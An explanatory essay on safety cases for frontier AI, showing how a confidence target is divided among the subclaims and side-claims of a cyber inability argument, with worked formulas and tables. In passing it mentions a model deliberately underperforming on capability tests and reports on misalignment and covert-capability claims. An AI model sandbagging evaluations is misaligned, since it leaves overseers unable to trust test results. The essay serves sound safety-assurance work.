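# Apportioning a confidence target across the subclaims of an AI inability argument

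## Inability arguments, their subclaims and what confidence in them means

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear, rail, aviation and offshore industries already use safety cases, and researchers are working out how to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The simplest kind is the inability argument, in which a developer argues that a model lacks the capability to cause a given harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which the developer argues that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not do serious harm even if it tried. The developer supports this by naming capability "red lines" and giving evidence that the system crosses none of them.

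Other kinds of safety argument assume that the model has the capability. A control argument relies on safeguards that stop the model from using it, while a trustworthiness argument relies on the model's dependable good behaviour. An inability argument relies on neither, so it has to hold with every safeguard switched off.

### The cyber template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in some detail. It is a template, an outline that a developer would fill in for a particular model. At its head stands a claim numbered C1.1: deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. C1.1 is the top-level claim, the conclusion that the whole argument has to establish. (In a complete safety case it would stand beside similar claims about, for example, biological weapons and loss of control.)

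Nobody can test C1.1 directly, so Goemans and colleagues split it into two subclaims. C2.1 is the claim that the system would not, in any realistic setting, give "uplift" to people carrying out conventional cyberattacks. Uplift means raising an attacker to the level of a more skilled class of attacker. C2.2 is the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, which resemble no known attack.

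Below C2.1, the subclaims move closer to what a tester can measure. The developer first lists risk models, each a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer must cover at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder. Each risk model then gets proxy tasks, such as finding a string of characters hidden in a target system, and a threshold score that marks the apprentice's level. Finally, the developer runs the tests and reports the scores, with evidence that the testers drew out the model's best performance. Scores below the threshold support the claim of "no unacceptable cyber risk" six levels above.

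C2.2 needs different support, because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The template calls for evidence that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case on finding one, and can take the system offline quickly. Half of the top-level split in this inability argument therefore rests on how fast the developer notices and reacts, not on what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues record two reasons to doubt that half: harm could arrive faster than anyone responds, and a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw its own product. A specific reason to doubt a claim, or a step of an argument, is usually called a defeater.

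### Subclaims, side-claims and conjunction

C2.1 and C2.2 are subclaims, statements that support a claim above them in the argument. C1.1 follows from them only if every attack is either conventional or novel. This assumption is a side-claim, a condition that must hold for a step of the argument to be sound.

That side-claim is true by definition, since a novel attack is one that is not conventional, but the side-claims lower down could be false. One is that the developer picked the right risk models. Another is that the proxy tasks and thresholds are adequate stand-ins for real attacks. A third is that a test can understate a model's ability in only two ways, through too little effort by the testers or deliberate underperformance by the model. Goemans and colleagues assume this last one without giving evidence. Side-claims are easy to overlook because they concern the argument and not the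 model, but a false one undermines the argument as much as a false subclaim does.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, extended the C2.2 branch with invented details and produced a neat illustration. Their claim is that no more than seven days pass between the detection of a novel type of attack and the system's removal from service. Three subclaims cover the activities involved: monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case, and carrying out an emergency protocol. All three activities could go exactly as promised and the total could still exceed seven days, if the work sat idle between one activity and the next. So Barrett and colleagues add a side-claim that the activities follow each other without delay. With S₁, S₂ and S₃ for the subclaims, W for the side-claim and C for the conclusion, the step has the form:

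S₁ and S₂ and S₃ and W, therefore C.

This is a conjunctive argument, one that establishes its conclusion only if every part is true. A false part does not make the conclusion false, though. A model that failed a badly chosen set of tasks may well be harmless; the developer has merely lost the reason for believing so. It follows that the probability that all the parts hold is a floor under the probability of the conclusion:

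P(C) ≥ P(S₁ and S₂ and S₃ and W).

A cautious assessor with no other grounds for believing C will use the floor as the working figure. Barrett and colleagues read the numbers in a similar way. They take a confidence of zero to mean that the argument does not adequately support the claim, and this does not prove that the system is dangerous.

### Where inability arguments stand in late 2026

The cyber inability argument has largely failed for the strongest models. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra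 succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which is the correct condition for testing an inability claim. There were no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result does not prove that they would beat a well-guarded company. But C2.1 is the claim that a model provides no uplift in any realistic setting, and it is hard to see how a developer could now defend that for either model. In other domains, safety arguments still rely heavily on limited capability. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for the evaluation group METR Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting on unintended aims was low.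 Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They worked from Anthropic's own report alone, and found it far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

### Confidence and doubt

The 2024 template treats every claim as binary, so a claim counts as wholly true once a developer has substantiated it. Goemans and colleagues call this a shortcoming and suggest giving each claim a probability instead. Evaluators already express degrees of confidence. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability, but found the tasks too few and too easy to provide one. It still judged the model "likely unable" to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, without saying how likely. In November,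 METR (2026) published a similar verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it was uncertain but thought full automation of AI research and development unlikely.

Confidence is an assessor's probability that a claim is true. Doubt is one minus confidence, so 95% confidence leaves 5% doubt. Both depend on the assessor and the available evidence, and two competent people may differ. When OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in the forthcoming Astra model, it was in effect reporting a doubt. (A model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.) The company had not yet concluded that Astra had this capability, but its confidence that Astra lacked it was too low to act on.

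A confidence figure also doesn't show how much the evidence changed the assessor's confidence. Suppose an assessor was already 94% sure that a small, old model could not help an attacker, and testing raised this to 95%. Suppose testing raised the figure for a much larger model from 50% to 95%. Confidence in both claims is now 95%, but testing added one percentage point in the first case and 45 in the second. Barrett and colleagues use this change, P(C given E) − P(C) for a claim C and evidence E, as one measure of the weight of evidence. The change matters to anyone reviewing an inability argument because a high figure that comes mostly from prior belief is only as reliable as that belief, and prior beliefs about what models cannot do have often turned out to be wrong.

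### Probabilities inside a claim

Many safety claims contain a probability, such as "The chance that this model causes serious harm within a year is below 1 in 1,000." That probability is different from an assessor's confidence in the claim. The claim is either true or false, and an assessor might be 95% or 60% confident that it is true.

Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny all day. If such forecasts have failed one time in 20, and that record is a fair guide to the future, she can add that she is 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting, not tomorrow's weather. The comparison is limited because a forecaster can check herself against thousands of past days, while the assessor of a frontier model has almost no earlier safety cases with known outcomes. The assessor's 95% therefore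 has to come from judgement.

Keeping the two figures apart has practical consequences. Take the 1 in 1,000 claim, held with 95% confidence, and suppose that if the claim is false the chance of harm is 1 in 10. The overall chance of harm is then at most

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006,

or about six in 1,000, and most of that comes from the second term. Tightening the claim to 1 in 10,000 while the confidence stays at 95% only brings the total down to about five in 1,000. Halving the doubt and leaving the claim alone brings it to about three and a half. An impressively small number inside a claim is worth little if the doubt about the claim is large.

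The word "risk" in C1.1 also implies a probability. Goemans and colleagues kept that threshold qualitative because they thought that tying evaluation results to a numerical risk level would suggest more rigour than the field has. They still favoured putting probabilities on the claims themselves, which is consistent because an assessor can be 90% confident in a claim that contains no number. It is also common for a claim's wording to include a probability. For example, the first of the main claims about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". "Unlikely" is part of the claim, so a reader still has to ask how confident Anthropic is that the claim is true.

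A developer can make a broad claim with lower confidence or a narrower claim with higher confidence. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. A developer who had given up on C2.1 for that model might still defend a claim limited to Elite targets, though that claim would support C1.1 much less. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows the same trade-off. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evidence was therefore good enough to support the claim of low risk, but not a claim that the models were still below the threshold.

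### Working up and working down

Once each part of the argument has a confidence attached, an assessor can propagate these confidences upwards, calculating from the evidence at the bottom to the claim at the top. Barrett and colleagues did this for a small fragment of the cyber argument and found that 95% confidence in the top claim required about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components.

Someone deciding whether to release a model starts with the confidence that the decision requires in the top-level claim, called the confidence target. The doubt budget is one minus the target, the total doubt that the subclaims and side-claims may share. Apportionment, or allocation, means deriving a requirement for each of these claims from the target. Engineers have long done the same with reliability targets for machines.

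Apportionment has many possible answers, whereas propagation has only one once the assessor has settled how the parts depend on one another. Suppose that the target for C1.1 is 90%, which leaves ten percentage points of doubt, and that C2.1 and C2.2 are the only parts in question. The developer could allow five points for each, or one point for C2.1 and nine for C2.2. The uneven split requires 99% confidence about conventional attacks and only 91% about novel ones. It may be more realistic, since a developer can test for conventional attacks but can do little more than watch for novel ones. But it also lets the developer be least sure about the attacks that nobody understands. The arithmetic permits both splits. Given a target for the whole, how strong must each part be, and what reasons are there for dividing the doubt one way rather than another?

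## How high the confidence target should be

A confidence target of 90% or 95% is arbitrary unless it is based on what would happen if the claim were false. Most people would accept a 5% chance of being wrong about a model that might at worst deface a few websites, but not about one that might black out a country. Barrett and colleagues state the general rule that the more harm a system could do, the more confidence its top-level claim needs. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on assessing risks to the public, similarly argues that the bigger a possible disaster is, the smaller the probability of it that people should tolerate.

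### From tolerable harm to permitted doubt

A short formula connects the tolerable probability of harm to the confidence target:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

R is the overall risk, and P(ok) is the assessor's confidence that the safety argument is correct. R(ok) is the risk if the argument is correct, and R(not ok) is the risk if it is not. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call reasoning with these quantities "chain of confidence" reasoning and credit it to *Dependability Assessment of Software for Safety Instrumentation and Control Systems*, a 2018 International Atomic Energy Agency publication on nuclear power plant software.

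*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) had already applied the same formula to global catastrophes. In its example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but the paper points out that an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall.

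To get a target, solve the formula backwards. If T is the highest overall risk that the decision-maker will tolerate, then

doubt ≤ (T − R(ok)) / (R(not ok) − R(ok)).

Suppose an inability claim leaves no risk if it is true, so R(ok) is zero. Suppose also that the chance of the harm in the first year of deployment would be 10% if the claim were false, and that a 0.1% chance over that year is tolerable. The probability that the claim is false can then be at most 0.1/10, or 1%, so the confidence target is 99%. The table gives the target for other values, still with R(ok) at zero.

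| Chance of harm if the claim is false | 1% tolerable | 0.1% tolerable | 0.01% tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | no minimum | 90% | 99% |

The confidence target rises quickly if R(ok), the chance of harm when the claim is true, is above zero. If R(ok) is 0.05%, that uses up half of the 0.1% tolerable risk, and the target in the 10% example rises from 99% to about 99.5%. If R(ok) is 0.1%, only certainty is enough.

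The size of the harm affects the target through T. One simple rule is to keep the expected loss constant, so that a harm ten times as large gets a tolerable probability ten times as small. In the 10% example, that would move the target from 99% to 99.9%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* raises, and calls reasonable, the worry that anyone could then prohibit almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. The formula partly answers this worry because the target depends on the ratio of T to R(not ok). A far-fetched disaster has a tiny T, but it is also very unlikely to happen even if the model is capable, and the two can offset each other. This only helps if somebody can estimate R(not ok) for such a disaster, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* concedes that a practical answer has to rely on expertise.

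### What happens if the claim is false

R(not ok) is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it is easy to misread. P(ok) in the formula is confidence in the argument, and an inability argument can fail even though the model is harmless. Suppose confidence in the argument is 90%, the model would turn out to be incapable anyway in half the cases where the argument fails, and a capable model brings a 10% chance of harm. R(not ok) is then 5%, and the overall risk is 0.5%. An assessor could instead use confidence in the claim, which is 95% here, with the full 10% chance of harm, and would again get 0.5%. Using the 90% with the 10% would wrongly double the overall risk to 1%.

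If R(not ok) is uncertain, the assessor should use its average. An assessor who thinks 1% and 50% are equally likely should enter 25.5%, nearly all of which comes from the 50% estimate. This cuts the permitted doubt in the example from 1% to about 0.4%.

Safeguards don't count towards the inability claim itself, but they lower the confidence it needs, because they reduce the expected harm if the claim is false. If filters and monitoring would cut the chance of harm from a capable model from 10% to 2%, the confidence in inability needed for release falls from 99% to 95%. A small first release has a similar effect. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that a new type of airliner does not need full lifetime assurance on its first day. It needs only enough for the first few aircraft and the first few months, and the record from that period supports the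 next step. Similarly, a model's first thousand users put less at stake than its first hundred million, provided that the developer can still withdraw it.

### Assuming the worst

An assessor who can't estimate R(not ok) at all can set it to 100%. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out the consequences of doing so. It starts from the case of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the 1990s. The reactor's software-based protection system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act). The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. The regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because the software was backed up by a simpler hardware system, for which a stronger claim could be justified.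 At one stage the reasoning seems to have been that anyone reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain.

Bishop and colleagues asked when that reasoning is valid. Let an expert have confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and be unwilling to say anything more. Many sets of beliefs fit this statement. In the most pessimistic one, the probability is exactly y if the claim is true, and the system fails every time if the claim is false. The overall chance of failure on a random demand is then at most

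(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

This is the chain of confidence with R(ok) = y and R(not ok) = 1. To support an overall figure of 1 in 1,000 with a claim of 1 in 10,000, x must be no more than about 0.0009, so the expert needs 99.91% confidence. Making the claim ten times stronger than necessary barely lowers the confidence required, since even an expert who claimed perfection (y = 0) would need 99.9%. Bishop and colleagues call the result very conservative, and too conservative for practical use when it rests on prior belief alone.

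A confidence of 99.91% would also be hard to justify. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. A 99.91% target allows 0.09% doubt, which is just below that range, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

Is the worst case reasonable for an inability claim? Taken literally, no. A model that can help an attacker does no harm until somebody with the motive uses it, picks a target and gets past the defences. There is also a second layer of pessimism in treating every failed argument as a false claim. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, consider giving a claim a probability of 0.5, for complete ignorance, when the justification for a step fails. (They then advise against using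 such numbers, which suggest more precision than the knowledge supports.)

For harms that many people would attempt, such as ordinary cybercrime, the worst-case assumption of a 100% chance of harm from a capable model is closer to the truth than it looks. If each attempt with such a model had a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. For an attack that only a handful of groups in the world would want to carry out, though, 100% is probably far too high.

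The target is much lower if the assessor can limit how wrong the claim might be. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, mention an assessor who is sure that any error is no more than a factor of 100. If a claim of 1 in 10,000 were false, the failure probability would then be at most 1 in 100, and the confidence needed to support 1 in 1,000 would fall from 99.91% to about 91%. They add that such limits are harder to defend. For AI models, they are harder still. On the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network test, ability went from no success with GPT-5.6 Sol to complete success with GPT-6 Astra. This comparison of two different models doesn't show that an assessor would misjudge either one by that much, but when ability can jump so far from one model to the next, an assessor has little basis for saying that an error would be small.

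The nuclear engineers could also reduce their doubt by testing. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000. In the worst case, where the system always fails if the expert is wrong, the expert can rely on only about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, this improves to about 1 in 1,750, because a system that always failed would have failed by then. The calculation requires tests that are statistically representative of real use and a perfect judge of whether each one succeeded. Capability evaluations meet neither condition, since proxy tasks only stand in for real use and a low score may reflect poor prompting. Clean results therefore reduce the doubt about an inability claim by less than the same number of clean demands would for a reactor's protection system.

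### A strong claim or a confident one

A developer who can't reach the target for one claim can try a different claim. Barrett and colleagues compare a very strong claim, that the deployed system poses no cyber risk at all, with a weaker one, that the probability of harm above some number of dollars or lives is no more than a stated percentage. A developer can be more confident in the weaker claim, because it is true whenever the strong one is and in some other cases, but it leaves more risk even when it is true.

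Weakening a claim is worthwhile only if confidence rises by enough to offset the extra risk that the weaker claim allows. Suppose the tolerable risk is still 0.1% and the chance of harm from a false claim is still 10%. A developer is 98% confident that the model poses no risk, and 99.6% confident that the risk is at most 0.05%. The strong claim gives an overall risk of 0.2%, which is too high, while the weaker claim gives about 0.09%, which is acceptable. If confidence in the weaker claim were only 99.2%, the overall risk would be about 0.13%, and that claim would fail too.

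The developer in this example can use both statements. Together they put a 98% probability on no risk, 1.6% on a risk of at most 0.05%, and 0.4% on the bad case, for a total risk of about 0.04%. So part of the trade-off comes from the habit of summarizing a safety case as a single claim with a single confidence level. Assessors who can honestly state their confidence at two or three levels of risk will get a lower and fairer figure.

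Experienced assessors often make the trade by instinct, claiming less than the evidence seems to support. Bloomfield and colleagues explain why this is sensible. They asked 12 safety experts to judge from a description how likely a protection system was to fail. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, yet the average failure rate implied by their beliefs was right at 1 in 100, because the remaining 10% of belief was spread over much higher rates. Given these numbers, a cautious assessor would place the system one safety integrity level lower (the levels are graded requirements for how dependable a safety function must be).

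### Who sets the number

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, leaves the confidence target to the developer. Under the fourth commitment of its safety chapter, signatories "commit to specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria", to deciding whether the model's risks are "acceptable", and to basing the decision to proceed on that. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models. The commitment specifies neither a tolerable probability of harm nor a level of confidence. METR (2025) published a template safety framework, based mainly on the code, with a section for the "risk acceptance determination" that a company would complete itself.

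Developers have mostly expressed their conclusions in words, such as OpenAI's "rule out" and Anthropic's "unlikely". A reader can't tell from either phrase whether 90% confidence would have been enough or 99.9% was needed. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that similar wording contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion, whose planners understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways.

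Other industries have firmer numbers. A catastrophic failure of a commercial aircraft must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Car and aircraft software standards also specify how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier AI had no such standard, so developers had to decide for themselves how much was enough.

But the aircraft figure is a limit on failures, T in the formula, and doesn't specify how confident an assessor must be that the aircraft meets it. Bishop and colleagues found safety standards "generally silent" on that question. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, partly addresses it. Bloomfield and colleagues note that its 1998 edition called for 70% confidence in data on hardware failures, but its part on software did not mention confidence. A British study group on nuclear safety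 discussed a principle that assessors should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", to complement the established rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted the principle by 2011.

AI regulators could therefore borrow a limit on harm from older industries more easily than a confidence target. If a regulator set the tolerable probability of a given harm, and the developer had to publish and defend its estimate of R(not ok), the confidence target would follow by division. At present, outsiders who think a developer's confidence is too low have no stated figure to judge it against.

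## Dividing the permitted doubt among the subclaims

A 95% confidence target leaves 5% doubt to divide among all the subclaims and side-claims of a conjunctive argument. The size of each share depends on how the separate doubts combine, for which there are two simple rules.

### Adding doubts or multiplying confidences

Take an argument with n parts, counting subclaims and side-claims alike, and write d₁ to dₙ for the doubts about them. The doubt in the whole is the probability that at least one part is false. With only two parts, A and B, it is

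P(A or B false) = d_A + d_B − P(both false).

The last term is needed because adding the two doubts counts the cases where both parts are false twice. Leaving the term out can only make the answer bigger, so the plain sum is an upper limit. The same holds for any number of parts:

doubt in the whole ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

This is the sum-of-doubts rule. The sum is also the number of false parts that the assessor should expect on average. If that number is 0.05, the chance that at least one part is false is exactly 5% if no two parts can be false together, and lower otherwise. The rule therefore holds however the parts depend on one another.

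The product rule starts from the cases where everything is true. The chance that A and B are both true is the chance that A is true, times the chance that B is true given A:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If A and B are independent, knowing that A is true makes no difference to the probability of B, and the second factor is simply P(B). With c₁ to cₙ for the confidences in n independent parts,

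confidence in the whole = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which set out a method of the same name for building safety cases, already contained both rules. Barrett and colleagues used them in their 2025 study of the cyber argument but made an error in the derivation. They state that the sum of the doubts is exact if the doubts are independent, but it is exact only if they are mutually exclusive. Two independent claims with 10% doubt each have a 1% chance of both being false, so the doubt in the pair is 19%, not 20%. The error doesn't affect their results, because they use the sum only as an upper limit.

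If two claims are each held at 90% confidence, confidence in the pair can range from 80%, if they are never false together, to 90%, if they are always false together. It can't be higher, because the pair can't be more likely than either claim alone. If the claims are independent, it is 81%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, suppose that any reasonable estimate lies between the results of adding the doubts and multiplying the confidences, here 80% and 81%. That range is too narrow for claims that tend to be true or false together. The subclaims of an inability argument usually concern one model tested by one team, so some of their doubts probably overlap, and both rules then underestimate the confidence. An assessor who wants to claim higher confidence because of the overlap has to show that it exists.

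### Equal shares

With a confidence target T and n parts that all get the same share, the sum-of-doubts rule allows each part a doubt of

(1 − T)/n,

and the product rule requires of each part a confidence of

T^(1/n).

The table gives the confidence that each part needs, first by sum of doubts and then by product.

| Number of parts | Target 90% | Target 95% | Target 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.67% / 96.55% | 98.33% / 98.30% | 99.67% / 99.67% |
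| 7 | 98.57% / 98.51% | 99.29% / 99.27% | 99.86% / 99.86% |
| 20 | 99.50% / 99.47% | 99.75% / 99.74% | 99.95% / 99.95% |

The two rules hardly differ here. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why by expanding the product. If every part has the same doubt d, then

(1 − d)ⁿ = 1 − nd + n(n − 1)/2 × d² − …

The first two terms give the sum-of-doubts answer. The third is the number of pairs of parts multiplied by the chance that both parts in a pair are false, and it is tiny when d is small. For seven parts with a doubt of 0.714% each, this term is about 0.1 percentage points, so the product rule gives 95.1% for the whole instead of the sum's 95%.

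The two rules give different results when the doubts are large. Bloomfield and Rushby tabulate confidence in a claim with five subclaims and one side-claim. When confidence in every part is 99%, both rules give 94% for the claim, but when it is 90%, the product gives 53% and the sum gives 40%.

The sum-of-doubts rule is the better choice for setting targets. It requires no assumption about dependence, and anyone can check the addition. With a 5% budget, it gives a total doubt at most an eighth of a percentage point higher than the product rule does. The product rule gives a noticeably lower total only when the doubts are so large that the argument would miss any serious target anyway.

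Verbal grades work poorly for dividing the permitted doubt, because the combined confidence depends heavily on the probability each grade stands for. *Assurance 2.0* considered letting assessors grade their confidence as low, medium or high, and suggested that a product of 15 to 25 "highs" might count as "medium". Twenty "highs" multiply to 82% if "high" means 99%, which could pass for "medium", but to only 36% if it means 95%.

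### The seven-day claim in full

An example from Barrett and colleagues shows how demanding the arithmetic is even for a small piece of a safety case. They divide a seven-day claim into three subclaims, which allow one day for detecting a novel attack, five for revising the safety case and one for withdrawing the model. Each subclaim rests on evidence and has a side-claim that the evidence is sound. For the withdrawal, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol, and the side-claim is that the test resembled real conditions. With a further side-claim about delays between the activities, the claim has seven parts.

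Barrett and colleagues made up a confidence for each part to illustrate the method. The last column of the table shows the confidence each part would need to meet a 95% target for the whole argument if all seven doubts shrank in the same proportion.

| Part | Illustrative confidence | Doubt | Needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 60% | 40% | 98.67% |
| Side-claim: detection evidence is sound | 80% | 20% | 99.33% |
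| Revision within five days | 90% | 10% | 99.67% |
| Side-claim: revision evidence is sound | 90% | 10% | 99.67% |
| Withdrawal within one day | 80% | 20% | 99.33% |
| Side-claim: withdrawal test was realistic | 70% | 30% | 99.00% |
| Side-claim: no delay between activities | 80% | 20% | 99.33% |

The product rule gives a confidence of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for detection, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for revision and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for withdrawal. Multiplying these together, and then by 0.8 for the last side-claim, gives about 0.17.

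The seven doubts add up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of minus 50%, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero. Zero is a lower limit on the confidence, because with doubts this large, the parts could be related so that at least one of them is always false.

Working down from a 95% target, with p for the confidence in each part, the two rules become

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929;

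p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927.

Each of the seven subclaims therefore needs about 99.3% confidence. An assessor who is that confident should be wrong about one such claim in 140. Total doubt would have to fall from 150% to 5%, a factor of 30, and the doubt about detection from 40% to 0.7%. Barrett and colleagues expect such figures to be very hard to reach, particularly for claims about the future. The fragment is also only a small part of the whole cyber argument.

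Is the independence assumption to blame for the low product? Bloomfield and Rushby came back to this example in 2025 and pointed out that detection, revision and withdrawal form a chain. Revision has five days counted from detection, so the confidence in it is already a confidence given that detection has happened. The same goes for withdrawal. The general rule for a conjunction is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

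which has no independence assumption in it. They conclude that for these three subclaims the product is exact. Their figure is about 22%, because they leave out the side-claim about delays, which brings it down to 17%. It is also exact only from the three subclaims upwards. The 48%, 81% and 56% came from multiplying confidence in the evidence by confidence in a side-claim, and that multiplication still has to be justified.

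The chain is useful for apportionment because a developer can set conditional targets. Assessors would give their confidence in the second part assuming the first is true, then in the third assuming the first two are true, and so on. If each confidence meets its target, the product meets the target for the whole, however the parts depend on one another. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, three subclaims have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, which multiply to 61%. But if the second is 89% likely given the first, and the third is 95% likely given both, the confidence in all three is 76%. It is difficult to get experts to answer the conditional question. Bloomfield and Rushby argued in 2022 that assessors do so implicitly, since they judge every claim as part of a case whose other claims have to be true. That may hold for someone who has read the whole case, but it is less likely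 for a specialist who sees only one claim.

The numbers for the seven-day claim are also pessimistic because the subclaims are stricter than the claim they support. Barrett and colleagues mention that a quicker revision of the safety case would leave more time for the withdrawal. A developer who took three days over the revision and two over the withdrawal would break the one-day limit on withdrawal but still meet the seven-day deadline. A developer with records of how long each activity takes could estimate the total time directly, and would probably get a higher confidence than by multiplying the subclaims' confidences.

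### Unequal shares

Equal shares are the easiest to calculate, but there is no reason to think every part can reach the same level of confidence. The developer can give part i any fraction wᵢ of the budget, as long as the fractions add up to one. Its permitted doubt is then wᵢ × (1 − T), or, by the product rule, its required confidence is T to the power wᵢ. The last column of the table above shows such a division, with a requirement of only 98.67% for detection, which has the most doubt now, and 99.67% for the two parts with the least.

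Often one part can't be improved enough. Suppose that six of the seven parts can improve, but nobody can get confidence in the realism of the withdrawal test above 97%, because a true test would mean taking a popular product offline. That part uses three of the five percentage points of permitted doubt. The other six share the remaining two points equally, so each needs about 99.67% confidence. The product rule gives nearly the same answer, 99.65%.

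The doubt left for the other six subclaims shrinks quickly as confidence in the stuck one falls. If the stuck one is at 96%, the others can have only a sixth of a percent of doubt each, so each needs 99.83% confidence. At 95%, the stuck one uses the entire budget, and the others would have to be certain.

Two subclaims that cannot be raised above 97% confidence carry 6% doubt between them, which is more than the permitted 5% even if the other five are certain. The product rule also falls short of 95%, since 0.97 × 0.97 is 94.1%. The developer could still reach 95% if the two subclaims tended to be false together. The chance of both being false would have to be at least 1%, compared with 0.09% if they were independent. This means that whenever one was false, the other would have to be false at least a third of the time. If the chance were exactly 1%, the other five subclaims would still have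 to be certain.

A more practical option is to enlarge the budget with better safeguards. If there is no risk when the claim is true, safeguards that halve the expected harm from a capable model raise the budget from 5% to 10%. The two stuck parts then leave 4% for the other five, which need 99.2% confidence each. The developer might also rewrite the argument to avoid relying on one of the stuck parts, or find a second, independent line of support for it.

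The arithmetic rules out divisions that exceed the total permitted doubt. The best of the remaining divisions depends largely on how hard it would be to reduce the doubt about each subclaim.

### Passing the budget down the argument

Most safety cases have several levels, and a subclaim near the top has subclaims and side-claims of its own. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, each claim's share of the doubt is the budget for everything directly beneath it, so the shares at the bottom add up to the budget at the top. Bloomfield and Rushby prove the same result from the bottom up, showing that doubt in the top-level claim is the sum of the doubts about all the evidence and assumptions at the bottom, however the argument in between is structured.

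The shape still affects the result when a developer divides the doubt equally at each level. In the seven-day example, the claim rests directly on four parts, the three subclaims and the side-claim about delays, so dividing 5% by four gives each part 1.25%. Each subclaim then splits its share equally between its evidence and its own side-claim, at 0.625% each. The side-claim about delays therefore needs 98.75% confidence, while the other six parts need about 99.4%. The flat division also stays within the budget and requires 99.3% for all seven parts. In the level-by-level division, the side-claim about delays gets twice as much doubt as each of the others only because it sits higher in the diagram, which is not a good reason. An assessor should check the shares at the bottom of the diagram before accepting such a division.

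The seven-day claim is one part of the support for C2.2, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Suppose the 95% target applies to C1.1, the claim of no unacceptable cyber risk, and that C2.1 and C2.2 are each allowed 2.5% doubt. (The side-claim that every attack is either conventional or novel is true by definition, so it needs no share.) Suppose also that C2.2 rests on the seven-day claim, two other subclaims and a side-claim. Splitting C2.2's share equally allows the seven-day claim about 0.6% doubt and each of its seven parts about 0.09%. Each part now requires 99.9% confidence instead of 99.3%, because the permitted doubt must also cover the rest of the argument.

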